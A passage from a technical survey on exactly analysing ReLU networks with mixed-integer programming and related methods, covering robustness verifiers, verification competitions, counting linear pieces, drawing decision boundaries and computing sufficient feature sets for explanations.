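| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 46 | 64% | 158.5 s | 100% | 12.1 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 54 | 24% | 263.0 s | 98% | 43.9 s |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 7% | 290.9 s | 67% | 171.1 s |

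Even with good bounds, the solver took under a second with 24 neurons but nearly failed with 70. Networks with 104 and 186 hidden neurons took an hour or more.

In another experiment, Fischetti and Jo looked for the image that produces a given neuron's highest output. Researchers had previously searched for such images by following the gradient uphill, which can stop at an image that is only better than its neighbours. When Fischetti and Jo tried a gradient method, it often failed to find any image that activated the neuron. For each neuron of the smallest network, the solver found the best image and proved it was the best within a second.

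They could see no recognisable pattern in these images. The images provably maximise the neurons' activations, so the lack of a pattern can't be blamed on the search, as it might be with a gradient search. The result is less surprising for the first hidden layer, where finding the maximum needs no solver. Every pixel with a positive weight is fully bright and every pixel with a negative weight is black, so the image shows only the signs of the weights. The search also covers every possible arrangement of pixels, and hardly any of these look like digits. A neuron could respond in an orderly way to real digits and still have its maximum at an image that resembles noise.

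### An exact error rate

In a paper released in 2017 and published in 2019, Tjeng and colleagues made the method work on much larger networks. They built a verifier, a program that proves or refutes a property of a network over a whole set of inputs. For each test image, it either finds a misclassified image within a given distance or proves that there is none. Such a verifier can also find the distance to the nearest misclassified image by repeating this check at different distances to narrow the range.

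The speed came mostly from details of the encoding covered earlier, such as computing bounds only over the permitted changes to one image. Keeping separate constants for a neuron's lower and upper bounds mattered most. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced both with the larger of the two, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds. The verifier also saved work by ruling out digits that could not have the highest score. On the main network, this eliminated between six and seven digits on average before the search began.

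On small digit networks, the verifier found minimum distances 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex, the leading exact verifier at the time. Tjeng and colleagues took Reluplex's times from another paper, so the comparison is rough, but different hardware could hardly explain so large a gap. They also compared their exact distances with lower limits from faster methods. Under the largest-coordinate distance, the best of these limits was less than half the true distance, so a network that tolerates changes of 0.1 would have been guaranteed to tolerate changes only up to about 0.05.

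Their main result was the first exact figure for the share of MNIST test images that a network can be made to misclassify. The network had 4,804 ReLU neurons, and Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had trained it to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. It misclassifies 1.89% of the unaltered test images and 4.38% after the worst permitted change to each. Checking the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors. The next table adds three networks with the same architecture, each trained for a larger change. The gradient attack starts from a random image within the permitted range and repeatedly follows the gradient towards a wrong answer.

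| Change allowed per pixel | Errors found by gradient attack | Exact share of errors | Earlier proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

The error rate found by the attack is close to the true rate at a limit of 0.1 but almost ten percentage points too low at 0.4. The attack misses errors most often when the nearest misclassified image is almost as far away as the limit allows, probably because few starting points then lead to it. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could therefore train a network to have its adversarial examples just inside the limit, which would make it look more robust under attack than it is.

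The largest network they tested classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and had 107,496 ReLU neurons, more than a thousand times as many as Fischetti and Jo's hardest case in the table. But for a typical photograph and a permitted change of 8/255 per colour value, only about 1,900 of these neurons were possibly unstable. The other 98% or so were stable and needed no binary variable.

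The result for this network is also not quite exact, because the verifier reached its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of the photographs. The share of errors therefore lies between 77.29% and 77.60%. Most of these errors occur even without adversarial changes. The network misclassifies 73% of the unaltered photographs because its training heavily favoured resistance to small changes over accuracy.

The number of unstable neurons predicts the running time much better than the total number of neurons does. The main network had 4,804 neurons, of which 121 were unstable on average, and took 3.5 seconds per image. Another digit network of the same size, but trained on adversarial examples, averaged 546 unstable neurons and took 136 seconds per image. A network with only 500 neurons, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds.

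### What a distance leaves out

The distance to the decision boundary does not explain why the network made its prediction. The example network assigns both (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) to the negative class, with the same score, −0.3, and the same largest-coordinate distance to the boundary, 0.15. But the first is negative because its coordinates are too low, and the second because they are too high. The nearest input across the boundary shows this difference, so it is worth reporting along with the distance.

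Comparisons between inputs also depend on how distance is measured. The points (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both have a score of 0.5 and a summed distance of 0.5, but under the largest-coordinate distance the second point is twice as far from the boundary as the first. Its x1 cannot rise and its x2 cannot fall, so the whole change has to come from one coordinate.

Neither distance closely matches what people see. Shifting a handwritten 7 by two pixels leaves it a 7 but changes many pixels by nearly their full range, so a guarantee for changes of 0.1 does not cover the shift. How to choose changes that keep an image looking the same is an open research problem, according to Tjeng and colleagues. Their verifier can handle other changes, such as blurring, if linear constraints describe the set of altered images.

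These results can rule out explanations. Suppose someone proposes that a network recognises a 0 by its closed loop. If changing three pixels elsewhere in the image turns the prediction into a 5 while the loop stays intact, that explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. A large distance gives weaker support to an explanation, since a network can be insensitive to small changes for many reasons.

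### Faster verifiers and harder networks

The leading verifiers now rely less on general-purpose solvers. The most successful, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation, which replaces each unstable ReLU with one straight line above it and another below. For the example network with both inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, substituting the upper line found earlier, y ≤ (x1 + x2 − 0.6)/2, into the score gives f ≥ 0.1 without a linear program. In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution from the output back to the inputs, which leaves a linear formula whose lowest value over a range of inputs is easy to compute.

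Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do fast. The line that bounds a ReLU from below can have any slope from 0 to 1, and α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes to tighten the final bound. If the bound is still too weak, α,β-CROWN branches on whether neurons are on or off, as a MIP solver does, but it bounds each branch by propagation.

Research groups compare their verifiers every year in the VNN-COMP competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600 in the main track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, though some of its problems allow only one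 pixel to change.

α,β-CROWN had won every year since 2021, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues in *Clip-and-Verify*, and it won again in July 2026. MIP still has a place in it. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the verifier switches to a MIP encoding for smaller networks, using tight bounds from propagation.

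Competition results may overstate how well verifiers perform. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the problems have been easy enough for verifiers to solve within tens of seconds. They tested networks that had not been trained to be easy to verify. One was a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, and each pixel could change by up to 0.026. Attacks had already shown that at most 90% of the images could be safe. α,β-CROWN proved 33% of them safe with a limit of 10 seconds per image and only 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds, which left half of the images undecided. A full MIP encoding also reached 40%, with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

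By contrast, α,β-CROWN decided every case on the network with 107,496 neurons and low accuracy, taking two seconds on average. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

Liao and colleagues' own method runs α,β-CROWN briefly and then uses MIP for the images that remain unresolved. It gives binary variables to only a few neurons at a time and leaves the others relaxed. It chooses these neurons by solving one linear program and using the solution to estimate how much the bound could improve if a given neuron were encoded exactly. The estimate is never too low, so a neuron with a small estimate can safely stay relaxed. The method then solves many small MIPs to tighten the bounds neuron by neuron through the network.

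This selection matches the accuracy of an earlier rule with about a sixth as many binary variables. On six difficult networks, the share of undecided images fell from 20–58% to 8–15%, with average times of 46 to 420 seconds per image. The largest of these networks has about 2 million parameters and 16,634 ReLU neurons. Relaxed neurons can still make the bounds too loose, so the method cannot settle every image, however long it runs. Within realistic time limits, though, it settles far more images than the full encoding does.

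### Language models

None of this extends easily to large language models, partly because of their size and partly because they are transformers. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to set how much each word draws on the others. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and a product of two variables is not linear.

Branching does not solve this problem. A ReLU neuron becomes exactly linear once branching fixes it as on or off, but a product a·b never becomes linear in this way. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the tightest linear constraints allow any value from 0 to 0.5 at a = b = 0.5, where the true product is 0.25. Splitting the ranges in half narrows the error, but no finite number of splits removes it. The exponentials and division in attention raise the same difficulty, as do the smooth activation functions that many language models use in place of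 ReLU.

Bound propagation can handle such functions by enclosing them between straight lines, which is how α,β-CROWN supports transformers. Its proofs are still valid because the lines enclose the true function, but it generally can't find the exact minimum distance. The networks involved are tiny. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark with two image transformers of about 70,000 parameters each, whereas large language models have billions. To make verification feasible, the designers used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The two networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

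One task in safeNLP, another benchmark in the same competition, is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLU neurons classifies the list. The verifier has to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in a box containing several rewordings of a sentence. Most points in the box do not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside it. A proof therefore covers only the small classifier within that box, and does not show how the language model would handle another sentence. Distances have a similar problem in language models generally, because text consists of separate words with nothing halfway between them.

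### Rounding and rechecking

So far, "exact" has meant exact for the formula that describes the network. But computers store numbers with limited precision, which affects both the solver and the network.

A typical solver accepts constraint violations of around a millionth and treats a binary variable as whole if it is within about 0.00001 of a whole number. Loose bounds can magnify these errors. The encoding limits a neuron's output by y ≤ u·z, which should force y to 0 when z is 0. If the bound u is 10,000 and the solver accepts z = 0.00001 as 0, a neuron that should be off can output 0.1. Tight bounds therefore make the answers more reliable as well as faster to compute. Very small weights beside large ones can also cause numerical problems, and Tjeng and colleagues suggest setting the smallest to 0, although this changes the network.

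The network's output also depends on how a computer runs it. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and near the boundary this can change the class. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one kind of hardware and failed on another. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples within a millionth of violating the property. With the tolerance, the number of wrong answers attributed to one verifier, CORA, rose from 2 to 20, and the fifth and sixth places switched.

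Tolerance can make contradictory answers count as correct. One verifier may prove that no counterexample exists while another produces one that violates the property only if the tolerance is allowed. Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026 to prevent this. A counterexample's input must now satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still earns its points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs extremely close to the boundary may still be classified differently depending on the details of the computation.

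Checking a minimum distance has two parts. The first is to confirm that the distance is no larger than reported, which anyone can do by running the actual network on the input x′. If the margin m is larger than the rounding error, the class change will also occur on other hardware.

Checking that no closer input exists is harder, because that claim depends on the whole search. To make it checkable, the solver can record its reasoning for each branch. For the example with both inputs between 0.3 and 0.7, the record would be the two branches worked out earlier, each with a lowest score of 0.1. For a larger network, the record lists which constraints to add up in each branch and with what multipliers, and a simple separate program can redo the sums in exact fractions. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. For now, the competition includes SoundnessBench,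 a benchmark in which every problem has a hidden counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof there almost certainly has a bug.

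## Splitting a network into its linear pieces

A verifier settles one question about a network at a time. Because a ReLU network is linear on each piece, we can also describe it completely by listing the formula and boundaries of every piece. This list is short enough to write down for the example network, but in larger networks it is hard to find the pieces and choose which ones to read.

### The formula of a piece

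The formula given earlier for one hidden layer extends to deeper networks. Take two hidden layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and bias vectors b₁ and b₂, followed by an output layer with weights W₃ and bias b₃. For a given input, let D₁ and D₂ be the diagonal on/off matrices of the two layers, like D in the earlier formula. Multiplying by D₁ sets the off neurons to zero, so the first layer outputs D₁(W₁x + b₁). Feeding this through the remaining layers gives

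f(x) = (W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The first bracket contains the coefficients of the inputs, and the second is the constant. Both can be computed without a solver, by running the network on the input to see which neurons are on and then multiplying matrices. The same calculation gives the edges of the piece, because every pre-activation within it is also a linear formula in the inputs, and the piece ends where a pre-activation changes sign.

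In the example network, both hidden neurons have weights (1, 1), their biases are 0 and −1, and their output weights are 1 and −2. At (0.4, 0.4) only the first neuron is on, so the coefficients are (1, 1) and the constant is −0.5. At (0.6, 0.6) both neurons are on, so the coefficients are 1·(1, 1) − 2·(1, 1) = (−1, −1) and the constant is −2·(−1) − 0.5 = 1.5. The score is 0.3 at both points.

Both sets of coefficients are exact, yet they have opposite signs. Like the gradient at (0, 0), each set is reliable only up to the edge of its piece, here the line x1 + x2 = 1. Features interact only across pieces, because the formula within each piece just adds up their separate effects.

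Re3, the method in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026), computes this formula for each input without MIP. The paper also estimates how far an input can move before leaving its piece. For a neuron in the first layer, this distance is the size of its pre-activation divided by the length of its weight vector. At (0.4, 0.4), the second neuron's pre-activation is −0.2 and its weight vector has length √2, so the edge is about 0.14 away.

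On a small dataset of flower measurements, the median distance was 0.145 for a network with two hidden layers and 0.109 for one with three, so the coefficients seem to hold over a shorter range in the deeper network. However, the formula as printed does not give a distance in the inputs for later layers, because it divides by weights that act on the previous layer's outputs. Dividing by the length of the neuron's combined coefficients within the piece would correct this.

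### Counting the pieces with a solver

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) introduced the first method for counting a trained network's linear pieces exactly. The method encodes the network as a MIP, using the split form described earlier, and the solver lists every combination of binary values that some permitted input can produce. After finding one solution, the solver continues through the same branch-and-bound tree until no new combination remains.

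When a pre-activation is exactly 0, the encoding allows its binary variable to be either 0 or 1, so the solver could count a pattern that never occurs. To prevent this, Serra and colleagues maximise the smallest output among the neurons marked as on and count a pattern only if this output is positive. If both inputs of the example network lie between 0 and 0.5, the solver can mark the second neuron as on only at (0.5, 0.5), where its output is 0, so the pattern does not count. Over the full square, the method finds three pieces: the two triangles and the single point (0, 0), where both neurons are off.

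Many of the 2ⁿ conceivable patterns of n neurons are geometrically impossible. Three neurons in one layer have eight conceivable patterns, but with two inputs their boundaries are three lines, which divide the plane into at most seven parts. In general, one hidden layer of n neurons with d inputs has at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) pieces, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of n.

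In deeper layers, the line where a neuron switches on can bend. Serra and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and three layers of two neurons. Its first layer computes a = ReLU(x2 − x1) and b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4), and one neuron in its second layer computes ReLU(4 − a − 3b). This neuron switches

- on the line x2 − x1 = 4 where only a is on
- on the line x1 + 2·x2 = 8 where both are on
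- on the line x1 + x2 = 16/3 where only b is on.

The three parts join at (0, 4), on the switching line of b, and at (8/3, 8/3), on the switching line of a. Together, the six neurons cut the plane into 20 pieces, so only 20 of the 64 possible activation patterns occur.

Their upper bound for a network with L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L is the sum of

C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L)

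over all whole numbers j₁ to j_L from 0 upwards that meet three conditions. Each j is at most the width of its own layer, at most the number of inputs, and at most n_k − j_k for every earlier layer k. The last condition reflects the fact that a layer with few neurons on can vary in only a few directions, which limits how finely later layers can divide its outputs. For the six-neuron network, the bound is 30, whereas the best earlier bound gives 64.

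Serra and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 22 hidden neurons in two layers, ten networks for each of the 21 ways to divide the neurons between the layers. They then counted each network's linear pieces over all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The median counting time was 0.5 (apparently in seconds) with one neuron in the first layer and 21 in the second. It rose to 240,000 with 19 in the first and 3 in the second, which would be almost three days on a machine with 40 processors.

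A narrow first layer limits how many linear pieces a network can have. The bound is 23 pieces for a layer of one neuron followed by a layer of 21, but 4,194,303 if the order is reversed. The trained networks also had fewer pieces when the narrow layer came first.

The effect of depth depends on the number of inputs. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, one wide layer can produce more pieces than several equal layers with the same total number of neurons. With 784 pixels, a single layer of 22 neurons can reach all 4,194,304 patterns, but two layers of 11 can reach at most 2,449,868. With few inputs, a deeper network can produce many more pieces. For a single input, three layers of three neurons can produce 64 pieces, while one layer of nine can produce only 10.

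The number of linear pieces was related to a classifier's training and test errors when every layer had at least four neurons. But networks with a very narrow layer could have many pieces and still perform badly.

### Pieces that contain data

Counting every piece can take days even with 22 neurons, so most methods list only the pieces that contain data. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes one such method, OpenBox, which doesn't require MIP. It runs the network on each training example and, whenever a new activation pattern appears, computes the formula and edges of that piece.

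One of their networks had two inputs and 22 hidden neurons, in layers of 4, 16 and 2. Its 20,000 training points fell into 266 pieces. Because the network has only two inputs, the bound from Serra and colleagues limits it to 6,028 pieces. The 266 is therefore less surprising than it looks next to the 2²² possible patterns, about 4.2 million, that Chu and colleagues compare it with.

They also trained networks with ten hidden neurons to distinguish small photographs of clothing. The training images fell into 78 pieces for ankle boots and bags, and into 23 for coats and pullovers. They displayed each piece's coefficients as an image. On coats and pullovers, the network reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for a single linear classifier, but its coefficients looked cluttered. When they restricted training to favour non-negative weights with many zeros, the coefficients highlighted recognisable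 parts such as the coat's collar, and accuracy barely changed, at 86.7%. Because this approach requires training a different network, it doesn't help explain one already in use.

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs around one input. OpenBox matched the network's probabilities on all 600 test images from each pair of classes, as expected, because it uses the network's own formula. LIME did not, and some of its values fell outside the range from 0 to 1. About half of the images had the same coefficients as their nearest neighbour. For the other half, the coefficients are not guaranteed to match. In the example network, two inputs on either side of an edge can have opposite coefficients.

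A decision tree can hold the same list of pieces. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert a network into a tree with one level for each hidden neuron. Each node tests whether its neuron is on, and each leaf contains the formula of one piece. For the example network, the first test is x1 + x2 > 0 and the second is x1 + x2 > 1. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes a similar conversion for networks that control machines.

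Ordinary decision trees are easy to follow because each test concerns one feature, such as whether an income exceeds a certain amount. In a tree built from a network, a test can combine every input, and Monke and colleagues acknowledge that these trees may be too complex to understand directly. They instead use the formulas in the leaves to calculate each feature's importance.

The RENTT algorithm uses no MIP either. A full tree could double in size with each neuron, so RENTT builds only the branches that training inputs follow. The resulting tree matches the network exactly on any input whose activation pattern occurs in the training data. Any other input requires adding the missing branch first.

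### Covering a whole region

Dethise and Canini use a MIP in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks* to describe every input in a region, including those far from any data. The solver finds one possible activation pattern, and they add a constraint that excludes it before solving again. For two neurons, the constraint (1 − z₁) + z₂ ≥ 1 excludes the pattern with the first on and the second off. When no solution remains, they have found every possible pattern in that region.

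Dethise and Canini applied this to Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of a streamed video. It has 25 inputs and two hidden layers, of 768 and 128 neurons. They fixed 23 inputs at their average values and varied only the connection speed and the amount of video already loaded. The chosen quality rose with both, as it should, but it jumped from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second. No point in this two-input slice led Pensieve to choose the available setting of 1,200, though it may still do so when the other inputs have different values.

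Another test used a network trained on a function that depends on different inputs in different quarters of a square. In several pieces, the network gave more weight to an irrelevant input than to a relevant one. Exact coefficients can reveal such mistakes because they describe what the network learned, even where this differs from the target function.

Each of their examples took between seconds and a few minutes, and a network's size did not reliably predict how long it would take. They do not expect the method to work for image classifiers or language models.

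Dethise and Canini also compute a single weight for each input by averaging its coefficients across the pieces, weighted by each piece's volume. This can hide an input's effect. In the example network, the two triangles have equal areas and opposite coefficients, so both inputs get a weight of 0 even though the score depends entirely on them. Averaging the absolute values would give each input a weight of 1 but lose the direction of its effect.

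Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, turn the edges of pieces into rules. Their intended use is control policies, which are networks that choose an autonomous system's actions. To explain why a network chose a class, they list the inequalities that define the piece and add the condition that this class has the highest score. They then solve one linear program per inequality to remove any that the others imply. At (0.4, 0.4) in the example network, the rule is 0.5 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 1. This rule is correct but narrower than necessary, because its upper limit is the edge of the piece, and the class stays positive until x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5.

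To explain why the network did not choose another class, they first check whether that class occurs in the same piece. If not, they search the patterns that differ in one neuron, then in two, and so on. They use linear programs without a MIP, and in the worst case the search covers all 2ⁿ patterns. A MIP could search more directly by minimising the number of neurons that change state. With either method, the piece with the fewest changed neurons need not be the closest in input space.

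Woods and colleagues report no experiments and say the rules still need testing with users. Each neuron can add an inequality, and each inequality can involve every input, so the rules for a large network would be very long.

### Drawing the decision boundary

Within one piece, every class score is linear, so two scores are equal along a flat segment. The segment is part of a straight line with two inputs and part of a plane with three. The full decision boundary consists of these segments, each ending at the edge of its piece. In the example network, the segment lies on x1 + x2 = 0.5 in the lower piece and on x1 + x2 = 1.5 in the upper piece.

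*SkelEx and BoundEx* (Pukowski and Lu, 2023) assembles the boundary this way without a MIP. The first algorithm, SkelEx, goes through the network layer by layer, cutting the input space into polygons wherever a neuron switches on or off and recording the neuron's output at each corner. BoundEx then compares the class scores in each polygon, cuts the polygon where the highest-scoring class changes, and joins neighbouring polygons of the same class. The lines between the joined areas are the decision boundary.

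They drew boundaries only for data with two inputs. One of their datasets describes a balance scale with four inputs, the weight and its distance from the centre on each side, which they reduced to two by multiplying weight by distance. Their software handles only flat polygons, and the method would take a lot of computation with more inputs anyway, since a box with d inputs has 2ᵈ corners. For most networks, a drawing can therefore show only a slice of the input space, as with Pensieve.

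Most of the lines that Pukowski and Lu found between pieces do not affect the decision boundary, like the diagonal in the example network. For a two-class decision, adding the constraint f = 0 to the counting program would make the solver list only the pieces that the boundary touches, though in a large network there could still be far too many to list.

### Too many pieces to read

Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, argue that exact pieces are impractical as explanations. The number of pieces grows quickly with depth, and a trained network may have a different activation pattern for almost every input, which makes explanations hard to compare.

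People often reply that data fall in only a few of the pieces. Counts from Barua and colleagues support this for some small networks. On each of five datasets, they trained one network with a single hidden layer of 8 neurons and another with layers of 16, 8 and 4. The table gives the number of pieces that contain training data.

| Dataset | Training records | Pieces, 8 neurons | Pieces, 28 neurons | Test records in largest piece, 8 neurons | Test records in largest piece, 28 neurons |
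|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 120 | 12 | 35 | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Wheat seeds | 168 | 26 | 52 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Phone motion | about 25,600 | 66 | 1,226 | 12.6% | 3.8% |
| Diabetes survey | about 203,000 | 14 | 1,456 | 66.6% | 5.4% |
| Spam emails | about 3,700 | 195 | 1,981 | 11.0% | 4.4% |

For the smaller diabetes network, two formulas cover 88% of the test records. The larger spam network has fewer than two training emails per piece. Its test emails fell into 507 pieces, and a list of pieces made from the training data would miss 235 of these, almost half, because they contained no training email. All of these networks are tiny by current standards.

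Another reply is to group similar pieces. Black, Sharkey and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) that neighbouring pieces differ in the state of only one neuron, so their formulas should usually be similar. They tested this idea on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT-2 small, a language model. In GPT-2, they recorded which neurons were on for many words in context and grouped the patterns that differed in the fewest neurons. Some groups in early layers contained related strings such as "http" and "https". A group in a later layer contained different terms for patients in medical trials.

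In InceptionV1, Black and colleagues counted the neurons that changed state between two images and divided by the distance between the images' activations in a hidden layer. This density was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network. They also expected the predicted class to change mainly where edges were dense, but when they scaled up a layer's activations, it often changed where edges were sparse.

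Similar patterns can have very different linear formulas. The two main pieces of the example network differ in only one neuron, but their coefficients are exact opposites. A single neuron usually matters less in a large network, but a group of similar patterns still has no single exact formula. In GPT-2, even an individual pattern has no exact linear formula, because the model uses attention and a smooth activation function.

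Black and colleagues also found meaningful groups using the activations themselves, without reducing them to on and off. Individual directions in activation space, the more usual unit of analysis, mostly had a single meaning too. Black and colleagues write that they are not sure the benefits of working with pieces justify the extra difficulty. A commenter on the online version of their paper, *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens*, objected that every ReLU network works by manipulating such pieces, even one with random weights. The existence of pieces therefore does not show that they are a useful unit for explanation. The difference between trained and untrained networks partly answers this objection, but the difference is small.

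Cheng and colleagues also group activation patterns, but they first train a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original. They then sort the imitation's activation patterns into a small number of groups and fit a new linear model to each. This leaves few enough formulas to read, but they only approximate the original network.

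## Finding the features that are enough for a decision

A list of linear pieces describes a network on every input, but understanding a single decision takes less information. If a network has rejected a loan application, it may be enough to know which entries on the form determined the rejection.

A sufficient set is a group of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. If income and existing debt form such a set for a refused application, the network refuses every applicant with the same income and debt, regardless of age or job.

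### Testing a set

To test whether a set of features is sufficient, we fix those features at their original values in the MIP, let every other feature vary over its permitted range, and require the predicted class to be different. If the solver proves that no input meets these conditions, the set is sufficient. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, an input that matches the original on every fixed feature but gets a different class. The program needs no objective because any counterexample shows that the set is insufficient.

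With more than two classes, the prediction can change when another class scores at least as high as the predicted class. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, give each of the other classes a binary variable that, when equal to 1, forces that class's score to be at least as high as the predicted class's score. They require at least one of these variables to be 1.

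At (1, 0), the example network has a score of 0.5 and predicts the positive class. With x1 fixed at 1 and x2 free, the solver can return (1, 1), where the score is −0.5. With x2 fixed at 0 and x1 free, it can return (0, 0), where the score is also −0.5. Neither feature is enough alone, so the only sufficient set contains both.

At (0.5, 0.5), which features are sufficient depends on the inputs allowed. If each input can move by at most 0.2, the lowest score is 0.1, as computed earlier, so the empty set is sufficient and no feature has to be fixed. Over the full square, the empty set fails because (0, 0) is negative, but either feature is enough alone. If x1 is fixed at 0.5, for example, x1 + x2 stays between 0.5 and 1.5, which is exactly the positive band.

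### Removing features one at a time

The set of all features is always sufficient, since it leaves nothing free to vary. The deletion algorithm starts from this set and goes through the features in some order. At each step, it frees one more feature and runs the test. If the solver finds no counterexample, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again permanently. An input with n features takes n tests.

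Removing any feature from the resulting set would make it insufficient. The algorithm kept each feature because the solver had found a counterexample with that feature free. Later steps only free more features, so removing that feature from the final set would still allow the same counterexample. Researchers call a sufficient set with this property an abductive explanation.

The order of deletion affects which set remains. At (0.5, 0.5), over the full square, freeing x1 first leaves {x2}, and freeing x2 first leaves {x1}. Order can also affect the size of the set. Suppose the score is 2a + b + c − 2, all three inputs range between 0 and 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If the algorithm starts with a, it can free a, because fixing b and c at 1 keeps the score at 0 or above, but it then has to keep both b and c. If it starts with b, it can free both b and c and keep only a. No feature can be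 removed from either {b, c} or {a}, but {b, c} is twice as large.

Finding the smallest set is much harder, and the usual method works in the opposite direction, from small candidates upwards. In the three-input example, it first tests the empty set and might get the counterexample (0, 0, 0). Any sufficient set must exclude this input by fixing at least one of the features that changed, a, b or c. It then tries {b} and gets (0, 1, 0), so any sufficient set must contain a or c. The candidate {a} meets both requirements and passes the test. The only smaller candidate, the empty set, has already failed, so {a} is a smallest set. The lists of changed features are contrastive sets, which are features whose change can alter the prediction while the rest stay fixed. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva prove a general duality between sufficient and contrastive sets in *On Relating Explanations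 and Adversarial Examples*.

### Twelve tables and some digits

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, were the first to compute sufficient sets for neural networks with a MIP. They used 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 records. Each network had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons and at least 92% accuracy. They ran CPLEX on a laptop and allowed 1,800 seconds to explain all the records in each dataset. The table shows averages per record for five of the datasets.

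| Dataset | Features | Set from deletion | Time | Smallest set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 s | 3.46 | 0.25 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 s | 9.39 | 2.89 s |
| Heart disease (Statlog) | 13 | 8.13 | 0.15 s | 7.09 | 1.01 s |
| Glass | 9 | 7.82 | 0.15 s | 7.68 | 0.29 s |
| Australian credit | 14 | 8.79 | 0.33 s | not finished | – |

Deletion averaged less than a second per record on every dataset. The sets it found contained 60.5% of the features on average across all 12 datasets. Set sizes varied widely within a dataset. In the credit data, they ranged from one feature to all 14, depending on the record.

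The search for the smallest sets ran out of time on three datasets. On the other nine, the smallest sets averaged 52.6% of the features, compared with about 58% for the sets found by deletion. Ignatiev and colleagues doubt that this difference is worth the extra time, and they are probably right for most purposes.

Ignatiev and colleagues also trained four networks separately on the voting records and explained each network's prediction for the same member. The four sufficient sets had three to five votes each, and no two were the same. An earlier method had found that a Bayesian network, a different kind of classifier, needed at least nine votes for this record. The researchers suggest that neural networks may generalise better, but small sets are weak evidence of that, because a network that predicted "Republican" for everyone would have an empty sufficient set for every record.

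Images were much harder, even for networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. Deletion took about 53 seconds per image and kept an average of 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500. The search for a smallest set never finished within an hour.

These pixels didn't form a recognisable picture of the digit. When the algorithm removed pixels row by row from the top left, the remaining ones filled the bottom of the image. Removing the pixels farthest from the centre first kept the middle, and removing dark pixels first kept the bright ones. All these sets are correct, but each gives a different impression of what the network relies on. The set for a 1 never followed the shape of the digit. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that a 1 often fits inside a 3, so some background pixels have to stay dark to rule out the 3.

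### Making the tests cheaper

Deletion on an image takes hundreds of tests, most of which differ from the previous one by a single pixel. Much of the later work is aimed at avoiding the solver or giving it an easier problem, without changing the resulting set.

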